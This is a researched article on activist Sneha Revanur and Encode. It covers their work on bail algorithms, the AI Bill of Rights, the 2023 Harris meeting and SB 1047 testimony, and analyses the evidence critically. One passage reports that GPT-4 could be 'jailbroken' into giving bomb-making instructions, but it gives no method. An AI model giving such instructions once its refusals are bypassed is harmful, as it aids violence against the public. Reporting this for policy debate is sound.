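# Sneha Revanur at the White House and in high-level AI policy meetings

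## Who is Sneha Revanur, and why was a student invited into government discussions of AI?

Sneha Revanur is an American activist who campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. She is president of Encode, an advocacy group she founded in San Jose, California, in July 2020, when she was 15. Until recently the group was called Encode Justice. In July 2023 Revanur was one of ten civil society leaders who met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House to discuss AI. The following year she testified in the California legislature for SB 1047, a bill to require developers of the largest AI models to take safety measures. She has also spoken at Davos and other public events.

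Revanur was an unusual guest at the meeting with Harris. She had just finished her first year at Williams College in Massachusetts, while the other guests included the president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and the chief executive of AARP, which advocates for older Americans. Her path to the meeting began with a fight over bail.

### The campaign against Proposition 25

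Some years before she founded Encode, Revanur read a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, into COMPAS, commercial software that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime. The reporters checked whether people scored in Broward County, Florida, faced new charges over the next two years. The software had marked as higher risk about 45 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants who did not. Revanur told Drollette in *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”*, published by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that this was "a rude awakening". Until then, she said, she had thought of algorithms as objective and neutral.

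The software's maker objected that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides had a point. When one group is rearrested more often than another, an imperfect score cannot mean the same thing for both groups and also produce false alarms at the same rate in both, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness to give up. Arguments about algorithmic bias (systematic unfairness towards some groups in a computer system's decisions) are therefore partly about values, and better data will not always settle them.

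Proposition 25 brought the issue to California. Under cash bail, arrested people must pay a sum set by a court to go free before trial, and those who cannot pay stay in jail. State legislators voted in 2018 to abolish the system. The bail bond industry, which stood to lose its business, gathered enough signatures to put the law to the voters in November 2020. A yes vote would have let the law take effect, and courts would then have used risk-assessment tools to sort many arrested people into low, medium and high risk, based on their estimated chance of missing court or committing a new crime. Low-risk people would generally have gone free, while high-risk people would have waited in custody for a judge's decision. The measure did not prescribe COMPAS, but Revanur's case relied on the proposed tools being, as she told Drollette, very similar to the one ProPublica had examined.

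She began with 20 or 30 students, many from her own and neighbouring schools. They contacted voters, wrote explanatory material and ran phone banks. They also worked with the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, according to *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, a profile in her college newspaper, The Williams Record. Voters rejected the measure by about 56 per cent to 44.

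The students probably had only a small part in that, though it is hard to say how much. Bail bond companies paid for most of the No campaign. The result also kept cash bail in place, which Revanur herself calls unjust. On its old website, Encode Justice claimed only that it "helped defeat" the measure, in coalition with other groups. The campaign mattered more for producing a group of students who had learned to lobby and wanted to keep doing it.

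By June 2021 the group had turned to problems closer to school, taking on software that watches pupils during remote exams and systems that try to predict which students will be violent, according to The Star's *‘Adults have failed’* (2021). That September it joined the ACLU of Massachusetts and the Student Immigrant Movement in a week of action against facial recognition in schools, according to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a hostile profile on a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups. The profile also names the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, as the main early funder. Encode lists testimony to state legislatures and city councils for limits on public use of facial recognition, so its members had experience with hearings well before 2023. The group later added disinformation and the loss of jobs to automation to its agenda.

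The group was still a volunteer network of high school and college students. Today Encode lists a staff of ten, including lawyers and a former legislative aide from Sacramento. Most of the staff are in Washington.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

That early agenda was entirely about harm that AI was already doing, or could do with technology already on sale. Revanur described her aim as "fair, equitable AI, especially within the criminal justice system" in *About Me*, an early page on her personal site. Present harms have identifiable victims, such as a defendant with the wrong score or an applicant whose CV no human reads. Investigators can often measure these harms by comparing a system's outputs with what happened, as ProPublica did. The usual remedies are audits, notice to the people affected, a right to reach a human being, and bans on particular uses.

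Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control. There are no past cases to count, so people concerned about this risk reason from what current models can do to what stronger ones might do. The remedies they propose would require developers to act before the harm occurs, by running safety tests, publishing plans and perhaps obtaining a licence.

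By 2023, people working on the two problems often disagreed. Those concerned with present harms complained that talk of future disaster distracted from people AI was already hurting and made the companies' products sound more powerful than they were. Those concerned with catastrophe answered that waiting for evidence made no sense when the harm might be impossible to undo. Revanur came to make that argument herself, telling Drollette that the damage from delay "could be unrecoverable".

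Encode Justice addressed both AI's more immediate harms and the risks of more advanced systems, rather than choosing between them. In October 2023, it published a joint letter to members of Congress with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its warnings about advanced AI. *Licensing For A Better Future* listed algorithmic bias, disinformation and job losses alongside "even larger-scale risks from increasingly powerful systems".

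As an example of the larger risks, Revanur told Drollette that AI built for drug discovery had designed tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. Researchers did run such an exercise and published it in 2022, but it produced only a list of candidate molecules on a computer, and they made none of them. The exercise was much stronger evidence of how easily a design tool can be repurposed than of how easily anyone could build a weapon.

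Revanur's concern about harms such as algorithmic bias got her into the White House, but catastrophic risk later became her main work. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) describes the ten guests as "consumer protection, labor, and civil rights leaders" and gives as examples scams against older people, a biased hiring algorithm and automated tracking of warehouse workers. Revanur's group had started with racial bias in bail decisions, so it fitted easily on that guest list. SB 1047, by contrast, was a bill about catastrophic risk. In a May 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Revanur told Zershaaneh Qureshi that in 2020 she had thought the main danger was AI that "wouldn't be good enough", a view she has since largely reversed.

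### Encode and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Revanur's first dealings with the White House came more than a year before the Harris meeting. They ran through the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the office that advises the president on science. In the autumn of 2021 its leaders announced that they would write a "bill of rights" for people affected by automated systems. The result, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, came out in October 2022. It has five principles:

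- systems should be safe and effective;
- they should not discriminate;
- they should protect people's data;
- people should know when a system is in use and why it reached its result;
- people should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human being.

The document is not binding. OSTP called it a white paper in the White House's *About This Document*, and Revanur told Drollette that it was a great starting point but still needed "regulations with real teeth".

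On its old website, Encode Justice claimed to have "helped shape" the Blueprint. Revanur told Drollette that Encode first came into contact with OSTP in early 2022, and that her role was to advise the office on the principles and make sure they reflected young people's priorities. The project then stalled while the agency changed leaders. Over the summer, Encode lobbied senators to revive it, and Revanur wrote an opinion article for *The Hill* with Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group in Washington.

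CAIDP's *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022) confirms parts of this. It lists Encode among the organisations that endorsed a statement to OSTP in May 2022, and Revanur among the signatories of a letter that October to the office's incoming director, Arati Prabhakar. The letter cannot have had much effect, since the White House released the Blueprint while CAIDP was still collecting signatures.

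*Listening to the American People*, the White House's account of the consultation, also confirms that OSTP met Encode, listing it among more than fifty organisations that included Google, Microsoft, Meta, the ACLU and the US Chamber of Commerce. But OSTP said that only some of these meetings dealt with ideas for the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), while others gave "useful general context", and it did not say which kind Encode's was. Nobody from Encode sat on the six public panels that OSTP co-hosted, and Encode is not among the bodies that answered its formal request for information on biometric technology. When officials announced the Blueprint, they said they had heard from "workers and high school students", which is consistent with Encode's account but does not name it.

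The White House confirms its contact with Encode, but no official source ties any principle or sentence of the Blueprint to Encode. By Revanur's own dating, the project was already public before Encode's first contact with the office. Other people had also raised some of the same worries. Panellists at one OSTP event, for instance, discussed remote exam proctoring. It is safe to say that Encode was consulted. The claim that it "helped shape" the Blueprint may be true, but it rests on Encode's own account. The contact still helps explain the later invitation, because the science office knew of Encode by 2023, and Prabhakar was in the room when Revanur met Harris.

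### The youth letter of spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Within days, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. Revanur was a first-year student at the time. In *Sneha Revanur*, TIME's entry on her in a list of influential people in AI, she said her friends were using ChatGPT for everything from emails to professors to break-up texts.

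That spring, probably around the end of April, Encode and nine other youth organisations sent their own open letter to congressional leaders and OSTP. InfluenceWatch dates the letter to May, but The Williams Record places it before Politico's 1 May article calling Revanur "the Greta Thunberg of AI".

In the letter, the ten groups mainly called for more young people on the boards that oversee AI and advise government about it, according to TIME, and for concrete regulation, according to The Williams Record. In the opening lines, which Encode reproduces, they wrote of "the urgency of acting to mitigate emerging technological threats" and of including their generation's voice. They also acknowledged what Revanur called a "growing tension" between present-day and longer-term risks.

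GPT-4 is the most likely reason for the timing. It had come out only weeks before, and Encode used it as the example when explaining its growing alarm. In their joint letter of October 2023, Encode and the Future of Life Institute cited early reports that users could "jailbreak" GPT-4, or get around its built-in refusals, and obtain instructions for making bombs. But Encode gave this explanation later, and the wider boom in chatbots would have been reason enough to write.

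Revanur argued that young people should have seats in policy discussions because her generation would live longest with the consequences of AI. She told TIME that lawmakers had taken decades to act on social media, long after the damage to young people was well documented, and that she expected the same delay with AI. She told The Williams Record that many members of Congress were "very old, very out of touch with technology".

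An obvious objection is that being young does not qualify anyone to judge an AI system, and that young people disagree with one another about AI. In the letter, Encode described itself as the world's largest network of its kind, with 600 students in 40 countries. Other counts from that year give 30 countries, and InfluenceWatch lists 600 members in more than 40 US *states* and 30 countries, so the letter's figure may be a mistake. Even 600 committed volunteers are a small group to speak for a generation. Revanur has since moved partly towards this view, telling Qureshi that it is "almost impossible" to claim to be the voice of the people on AI because opinions are so varied and often half-formed.

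Neither Congress nor OSTP appears to have published a reply. TIME reports that Revanur was invited to the Harris meeting "soon after" the letter. The letter and the press attention around it can only have helped, but the invitation may not have been a response to it. The White House had already had Encode on its list since 2022, the meeting was about the kind of harm Encode had become known for addressing, and officials did not mention the letter in their summary. Revanur gives luck much of the credit, telling Drollette, "We just jumped into the space at the exact right moment."

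### Where she has spoken, and what record remains

Revanur's appearances fall into three settings, and they leave very different evidence.

The Harris meeting was a convening, in which officials invite outsiders, usually let the press hear some opening remarks, and then continue in private. Afterwards the government office may publish a readout, or short official summary. A journalist representing the whole press corps may also file a pool report, which is a set of notes on the open part. The White House readout of July 2023 lists Revanur by name but attributes every argument to "civil society leaders" or to participants in general, so anyone who wants to know what she said in private depends on her own account or another guest's.

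Legislative hearings are public. In California, committee members hear witnesses for and against a bill, can question them, and then vote. Video usually survives, so readers can check Revanur's testimony for SB 1047 word for word, along with the replies of the bill's opponents. But witnesses get only a few minutes, and much of the bargaining over a bill happens outside the hearing.

Public panels don't make decisions, and a moderator asks the questions. Some organisers post a full recording, but others post little more than a speaker's biography. *Sneha Revanur*, a biography from the SXSW festival in Austin, Texas, gives her age as 18 and Encode's membership as 700, and lists the roundtable with Harris as her latest credential.

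## What happened at Vice President Harris's July 2023 meeting on AI, and what did Revanur say?

On 12 July 2023, Vice President Harris met ten leaders of unions, civil rights groups and other advocacy organisations in her ceremonial office in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House. Reporters saw about ten minutes of the meeting. Revanur spoke after they had left, and nobody appears to have published what she said. The evidence about her part consists of one sentence in another guest's remarks and a short post of her own.

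### The people in the room

Harris brought OSTP director Arati Prabhakar, White House domestic policy adviser Neera Tanden and Gender Policy Council head Jen Klein. Staff from the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Management and Budget also attended, according to CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI*. The budget office was a useful audience because it was about to publish draft guidance on how federal agencies buy and use AI.

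Most of the guests ran well-established national organisations. Liz Shuler came from the AFL-CIO and Jo Ann Jenkins from AARP. Maya Wiley led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of rights groups, and Janet Murguía led UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation. Lisa Rice led the National Fair Housing Alliance, and Susan Henderson led the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Harlan Yu of Upturn and Mary Anne Franks of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative specialised in how technology affects people's rights.

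Revanur was 18 and the only guest from a youth organisation. Shuler's federation had nearly 13 million members, according to TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns*, while Encode had between 600 and 800. Revanur did not accept that this made her less qualified. She told The Washington Post that summer, in an article reproduced in Encode Justice's *In the News*, that policymakers cared too much about computer science doctorates and years on Capitol Hill, and too little about "the credential of lived experience". Her argument is a good one for cameras in school corridors, which students see every day and officials do not, but it is weaker for the risks of advanced AI, which nobody had lived through.

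She may also have had some political value to a Democratic White House. In the spring she had told Politico that Encode planned to endorse a candidate in the 2024 presidential race and was watching what President Biden did on AI. Officials never explained why they chose her, so it is hard to know whether this influenced their decision.

In its biography of Revanur, Encode calls her the youngest participant invited. Organisers of a French peace forum repeated the claim in their speaker biography. The White House did not publish the guests' ages, but the claim is plausible because the other nine ran national organisations.

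### The other White House meetings of 2023

Officials met separately with companies, technologists, unions and rights groups in 2023. On 4 May, Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and Biden dropped in. The White House list of participants also includes the commerce secretary, the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser. They discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how to test those systems, and how to protect them from attack. None of those three officials is on the official list for the July meeting. The companies met more senior officials, perhaps because the White House wanted something that only the companies could provide.

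In June Biden met AI experts and researchers in San Francisco. One guest was Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who is not related to the vice president. In an NPR interview carried by KALW (2023), he said, "we didn't focus on the specific regulatory proposals".

Eleven union representatives then met officials on Friday 30 June. Some accounts put this session in July, probably because the White House's first summary, preserved in the American Presidency Project's *Readout of White House Listening Session with Union Leaders* (2023), is dated 3 July and begins with the word "Today". The archived White House version (2023) gives the June date. The union leaders described employers who used AI to track how fast people worked, often inaccurately, and said that this raised stress and harmed workers' mental health.

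The Harris meeting came twelve days later. Nine days after that, Biden hosted seven AI companies to announce their voluntary safety commitments, which had no legal force. The White House had probably settled most of the terms by the time the rights groups met with Harris. That day, officials were already telling reporters that they had "secured independent commitments from leading AI developers".

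### What Harris said in public

Gerren Keith Gaynor of theGrio, a news site with a mainly Black readership, was the pool reporter that day. Gaynor (2023) recorded in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* that reporters entered at 1:16 pm and Prabhakar spoke first. Harris spoke from 1:19 to 1:27, and staff ushered the press out shortly afterwards. The White House streamed these opening remarks live.

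Harris said she planned to listen more than she talked. She spoke of racial bias, misinformation and AI's effect on the justice system, and said it was important to understand what data the systems learn from. She mainly argued that the country faced a "false choice" between advancing innovation and protecting consumers, according to The Hill's *Harris huddles with civil rights leaders on AI* (2023). "We can do both," she said. She said the government should not "in any way slow down innovation" that improves people's lives, but must also make sure that "we are not trampling on people's rights".

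This is more convincing for some harms than for others. Fixing hiring software that rejects good candidates because they are women helps the employer as well as the candidates. Givens similarly argued in the meeting that a faulty or discriminatory system also hurts the businesses and agencies that rely on it. But requiring developers to test a powerful model before releasing it will usually cause some delay, and officials then have to choose how much to accept. Harris did not say how she would make that choice.

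Press coverage included little of what the guests thought. The Washington Examiner's *Kamala Harris explains AI at meeting* (2023) was mostly about Harris's definition of AI ("AI is kind of a fancy thing"). The Hill named four of the guests and theGrio quoted Shuler and Wiley at length, but neither outlet mentioned Revanur.

### What the guests raised in private

The official readout is weak evidence of what the guests said. The White House attributed the examples of scams, biased hiring software and tracked warehouse workers to them, but an official had given reporters the same three examples in almost the same words before the discussion began. Part of that briefing referred to "tomorrow's meeting", so staff had evidently drafted it the day before.

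The guests may still have raised all three. Givens referred to fraud issues that AARP had brought up, and Wiley gave theGrio the example of an Amazon hiring algorithm that discriminated against women. The unions had also told officials in June about workers being tracked. Officials may have collected the examples from the guests in advance, as ordinary preparation. Either way, the readout does not show whether anything unexpected came up.

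Attendees told CyberScoop that the group had also discussed deepfakes, software that decides who gets public benefits, and police use of AI. Givens said the White House gave no immediate feedback on policing. Shuler told TheGrio that she had warned about replacing government employees with AI, because public-sector jobs have been a route into the middle class for many Black workers.

Wiley wanted the government to enforce Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. She also wanted companies to find and fix problems first, since "we'd rather prevent people from being harmed than litigate after they are". Prabhakar told theGrio that many of the harms were "already against the law" and that four federal agencies had promised to enforce it. This answered only half of Wiley's point, because enforcement usually starts after someone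 has been harmed.

Givens's is the only full contribution on record, because her organisation published it in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI* (2023). It would take about four minutes to read aloud. She began by warning that the new interest in generative AI, and in the long-term risks of very capable models, could distract from harm that AI was already doing. She then asked for three things:

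- a policy for every federal agency that develops, buys, uses or funds AI, following the principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights;
- specific directives on the harms the guests had described, including discrimination in federal and federally funded programmes;
- more guidance and enforcement aimed at companies, perhaps with a task force and shared technical tools for the enforcement agencies.

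The administration could carry out these requests without waiting for Congress, and Givens addressed them to the officials who could act on them. It is impossible to tell whether Revanur's contribution was as specific.

### What is known of Revanur's part

When Givens asked for a directive on discrimination, she said she was building on "the concerns raised by" Wiley and Revanur. Revanur had therefore already spoken and had raised something related to discrimination in government programmes. Her concern could have been bail, school surveillance or something else. There is a small doubt about even this, because Givens may have written her text beforehand and relied on an agreed order of speakers. But the Center for Democracy and Technology published the text after the meeting as her remarks, and nobody else has published anything about what Revanur raised.

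Revanur gave her own account in a post on X dated 18 July, which Encode Justice reproduces with the Washington Post article. She wrote that "we discussed" the use of ChatGPT in schools, the effect of algorithms on young people's mental health and the dangers of advanced AI, among other things. The other guests mentioned none of these three topics to reporters, and the readout refers only generally to "current and potential risks". It is unclear from "we discussed" who raised each topic and how long the group spent on it.

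The mention of advanced AI is interesting because Revanur had told Politico that spring that Encode used to be "somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI" and was now "pivoting". If the group discussed those risks, it did so in a meeting about present harms, where at least one guest was warning officials not to be distracted by the longer-term danger. Neither Revanur nor Givens has described any disagreement between them.

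In the same post Revanur wrote, "Never before has a young person had a voice in federal AI policy!" That cannot be right if Encode was advising OSTP on the Blueprint in 2022, as it says it was. Alondra Nelson, who led the project as the office's acting director, supports Encode's claim. She told The Washington Post that its student members had brought policy issues "to life" for her office by describing facial recognition cameras in school hallways and the anxiety that constant surveillance caused. No official has given a comparable account of Revanur's contribution in July.

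In her best-known comment on the meeting, from the same newspaper article, Revanur called it "a pretty significant turning point" in the "increasing legitimization of youth voices in the space". She similarly told TIME that young people were for the first time "being treated as the critical stakeholders that we are". She was pleased that the White House had invited a young person and treated her as a serious participant, but she did not claim in either interview that she had changed anyone's mind or won a promise.

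Longer interviews with Revanur don't cover what happened at the meeting either. Drollette's came out afterward and mentions the White House invitation in its introduction, but the published version has no question about the meeting itself. The Williams Record profiled her before the meeting took place.

### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful systems to notify the government when training them and to share their safety test results. It also directed agencies to give landlords, benefits programmes and federal contractors guidance on preventing discrimination by algorithms, to develop ways of labelling AI-generated content, and to study the effects of AI on jobs.

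Several of these measures match what the guests had asked for. The order included directives on discrimination, which Givens had wanted. Policing had drawn no immediate feedback in July, but the order called for best practices on predictive policing, pretrial release and risk assessments, the kind of tool Encode's founders had campaigned against. The order also addressed two topics from Revanur's post, advanced AI through the safety tests and classrooms through new resources for teachers. The order's official summary doesn't mention another of her topics, youth mental health, although Biden complained at the signing that AI was making social media more addictive for teenagers.

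However, an order this broad would match almost any list of worries about AI, and the White House had been planning to act before the meeting. Reporters learned on 12 July that the administration was "weighing and planning action in the coming months". By 21 July officials had said publicly that they were drafting an executive order, in a fact sheet preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). That fact sheet and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), released in September, both list the Harris meeting as part of the administration's work on AI, but neither connects it with any provision of the order.

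White House officials did not mention the meeting when they announced the executive order. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the commitments of 15 companies and consultations with twenty countries and the European Union. Harris, introducing Biden at the signing, recalled the meetings that led to the Blueprint and "extensive engagement with the leading AI companies".

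Biden came closest to acknowledging the July guests when he said the civil rights provisions had come "with the help of civil rights leaders here today", according to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). Some of those leaders may well have been at the Harris meeting, but he didn't name them or mention the meeting. It is reasonable to think that rights groups as a whole influenced the order, through years of lobbying as well as the July meeting, but nothing public connects any part of it to Revanur.

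President Trump revoked the order, then less than fifteen months old, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He later notified the House of Representatives of the revocation in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Agencies had already acted on many of the order's instructions, so Trump issued a second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of January, telling his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the first order.

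## What did Revanur argue in the California hearings on SB 1047, and how was she answered?

Revanur testified for SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, twice in 2024. She spoke to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April and to the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 18 June. Each side had two main witnesses, and each witness had two minutes.

A witness database run by CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, lists no other testimony by her in the state legislature, and she does not appear to have testified in Congress. Nathan Calvin, who testified alongside her in April, spoke for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and is now Encode's general counsel.

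That group was one of the bill's three co-sponsors, along with Encode and Economic Security California Action. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and works with its author on the text. Revanur told Qureshi that co-sponsoring the bill put Encode "in the room" for many of the negotiations, although she credited Wiener with steering them. Her four minutes of testimony were therefore a small part of Encode's work on the bill. The rest is much harder to trace because the committees' staff did not say which wording came from which sponsor.

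### What the bill required

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and models trained with more tend to perform better. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the April hearing, Wiener believed the largest models of the time had used about a tenth of that.

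The bill changed considerably between the two hearings:

| | 2 April | 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, plus heavily retrained versions of such models |
| Before training | Developer decides whether it can rule out dangerous abilities; if it can't, it needs safeguards and a way to shut the model down | Every covered developer needs safeguards, a way to shut the model down and a written safety plan |
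| Before release | Further testing if the developer has not ruled out danger; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | Risk assessment for every covered model; no release if there is an unreasonable risk; outside audits from 2028 |

Both versions dealt with very large harms, including weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million in damage, and equally costly crimes by an AI system acting on its own. The state attorney general could sue a developer and seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, or 30 per cent for a later violation. The bill also protected whistleblowers and provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

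### April: social media, fake video and cloned voices

Revanur spoke first in April. She said that society had already failed to control social media, and that she had seen her peers "grow addicted to screens and be nudged to suicide", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). She then described two recent OpenAI systems. Sora makes realistic video from a short text description, and Voice Engine, announced only days earlier, imitates a person's voice from a short recording. She said she was scared that the risk of severe harm was growing along with AI's abilities. She argued that, with Congress stalled, California had to set safety standards and establish CalCompute, so that young innovators had "a chance to compete".

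The comparison with social media is a fairly good argument against waiting. Wiener used it too, asking how many laws Congress had passed on social media and data privacy. But it is a weak argument for this bill, which did nothing about addictive apps. Researchers also disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health, and the only evidence Revanur offered was what she had seen herself.

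Her AI examples, Sora and Voice Engine, have a similar problem. They showed how quickly the technology was improving, but the obvious dangers of fake video and cloned voices are fraud and impersonation. The bill addressed mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, and it was intended for models larger than any then in existence, so it probably would not have applied to either system.

Revanur did not mention weapons or attacks on infrastructure at either hearing, though the other witnesses for the bill did. Calvin cited the White House's concern about cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and in June Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action talked about AI that could take down the state's electric grid or cause a pandemic. The sponsors may have planned this division, with Revanur speaking for the people who would live with the results.

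Revanur correctly argued that Congress had done little, but she left out Biden's executive order and its reporting rules. Business groups wanted California to wait for federal standards that were still being prepared. Wiener replied that the order's future was in doubt, and he turned out to be right.

CalCompute was also further from being built than Revanur made it sound. The bill required the state to hire consultants to plan it and allowed private donations towards the cost, and the state budget was tight at the time. CalCompute was popular, though, and even Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised that part of it.

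Encode's written submission was more closely tied to the bill. It listed testing before release, protection against hackers, limits on dangerous abilities and monitoring after release, and called these "best practices already in use by leading companies". Revanur mentioned none of this in her spoken statement in April, but the point about existing practice became central in June.

### June: turning promises into law

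Revanur opened and closed the two statements in almost the same words, but in the middle of the second she replaced her discussion of social media and the OpenAI systems with an argument about the companies. She said trust in them was crumbling because they were racing to release stronger models "without regard for the large-scale risks". She argued that history showed industry "cannot be blindly trusted to self-regulate", especially when safety reduced profits. The companies were fighting the bill, she said, even though they had voluntarily made similar promises, and it was "time to codify those into law", according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

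She gave no evidence that trust was crumbling, though some existed. Earlier that month, current and former employees of leading AI companies had published an open letter saying that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. Committee staff quoted the letter at the start of their analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

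Revanur's best argument was the companies' own promises, which helped answer the complaint that the bill demanded the impossible. In July 2023, companies had voluntarily committed to test systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased models from theft. Senate Judiciary Committee staff compared these promises with the bill and found the safeguards similar. Kagan added that Google, Meta and OpenAI had made further promises in Seoul a month before the June hearing.

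It is a little awkward to say both that companies disregard the risks and that they have already promised to deal with them. Wiener and Kagan explained the connection better than Revanur did. Wiener said that even if every company meant to keep its word, nobody knew who would be running it in five years or how much pressure they would face to make a profit. Kagan said that relying on promises punishes responsible companies, which fall behind their competitors.

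However, the promises resembled only part of the bill. A company that broke a promise risked its reputation, but breaking the law could bring a large penalty or a court order to delete its model. The promises are good evidence that developers thought testing was feasible, but they don't show that developers had agreed to be sued over it. Wiener himself thought the opponents' real objection was to liability.

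Revanur also said that the bill would clarify developers' duty of care by "building upon existing tort law", which lets people sue over injuries caused by carelessness. That is partly true. Wiener told the committee that someone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, although it was unclear how the courts would rule. But tort cases usually start after an injury, and SB 1047 would have imposed duties before a developer began training, which is a bigger change than "clarify" suggests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the June hearing, said more directly that the current model of law was to wait until the harm exists, and that the bill was an attempt to prevent it.

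### The opponents' case

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce testified against the bill both times. In April she said that its requirements were vague and perhaps technically infeasible. The chamber and its allies wrote in a letter that a developer had to judge whether a model was safe before training it, but could only test the model by training it. Senate staff replied that a developer unable to rule out danger could still go ahead if it put safeguards in place. But they also thought some of the language "arguably overly vague", and the Assembly committee later removed the provision. The opponents were at least partly right on this point, and the bill improved because of it.

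Daylami's second objection was that developers could be liable when someone else got around a model's safeguards and misused it. In an article after the April hearing, CalChamber argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Wiener answered in June that the bill's liability was much narrower than existing law allowed. He said that only the attorney general could sue, and only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had not done its safety evaluation. He had refused to add a licence requirement, a right for private individuals to sue, or strict liability, which applies even to developers who acted reasonably.

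Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, then asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits. Wiener said it would not, so the new liability would have been added to existing liability. Wiener also made the new liability sound narrower than it was. Under the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered, the attorney general could go to court over an imminent threat to public safety before any harm occurred. A developer that had done its evaluation would still have broken the law by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

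Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would protect large companies from small ones. Its witness said in April that computing was improving so quickly that start-ups would soon cross the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Wiener pointed out that the group's members included Google, Meta and Amazon, and found it odd that they would oppose a bill for favouring them. His reply was a fair comment on the group's motives but didn't answer its argument.

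The new cost condition was a better answer. From June, the bill would not cover a model that a start-up could train for less than $100 million, even if training it took more than 10^26 operations. Assembly staff noted a drawback, which was that if such models turned out to be dangerous, the legislature would have to change the law to cover them.

A San Diego weather-forecasting company also testified in June. Its representative accepted that the bill would not cover its current model, but said that small firms build on large models and could lose their products if those models were shut down. A court could indeed order a shutdown. The representative also worried that the company might eventually spend a total of $100 million on training. That worry seems misplaced, because the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model.

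Assembly member Jacqui Irwin asked how long safety testing takes. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said it took less than ten weeks for the models then available. He estimated the cost at between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million, or a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. Wiener had brought Painter to answer technical questions, but METR took no position on the bill.

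On those figures, testing alone seems unlikely to have driven developers out of California. But Painter's estimate left out legal advice, stronger security, outside audits and the risk of being sued, the costs that worried CalChamber most.

### How the legislators responded

Nobody asked Revanur a question at either hearing, and no opponent replied to her directly, though two senators took up something she had said. Legislators mostly questioned Wiener. In April, for example, the chair, Thomas Umberg, asked him whether a company that was 1 per cent at fault might have to pay all the damages.

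Roger Niello, a Republican, doubted that California could prevent these harms if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. He then said that one of the witnesses had made an important point:

- "all eyes are on California", as Revanur had put it, so the state might pass something that would guide others;
- that was why he was "not going to vote no".

Her line clearly gave him a reason, though perhaps not the only one. He had already said he would neither support nor oppose the bill, out of respect for Wiener's effort. His abstention also had little practical value, because a bill in a California committee needs a majority of the members to vote yes.

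María Elena Durazo, a Democrat, praised the "first witness" for talking about equity, and said that millions of Californians still had no internet connection. She asked Wiener to deal with the issue "in a much more specific way". Revanur had said little about equity, beyond calling Encode a movement for "safe, equitable AI" and saying she wanted the technology to benefit everyone. Wiener mentioned CalCompute, the bill's rules on fair pricing and a separate bill by Bauer-Kahan on algorithmic discrimination, but did not promise an amendment. Durazo had noticed a gap between the concerns that led Revanur to found Encode and the bill she now supported.

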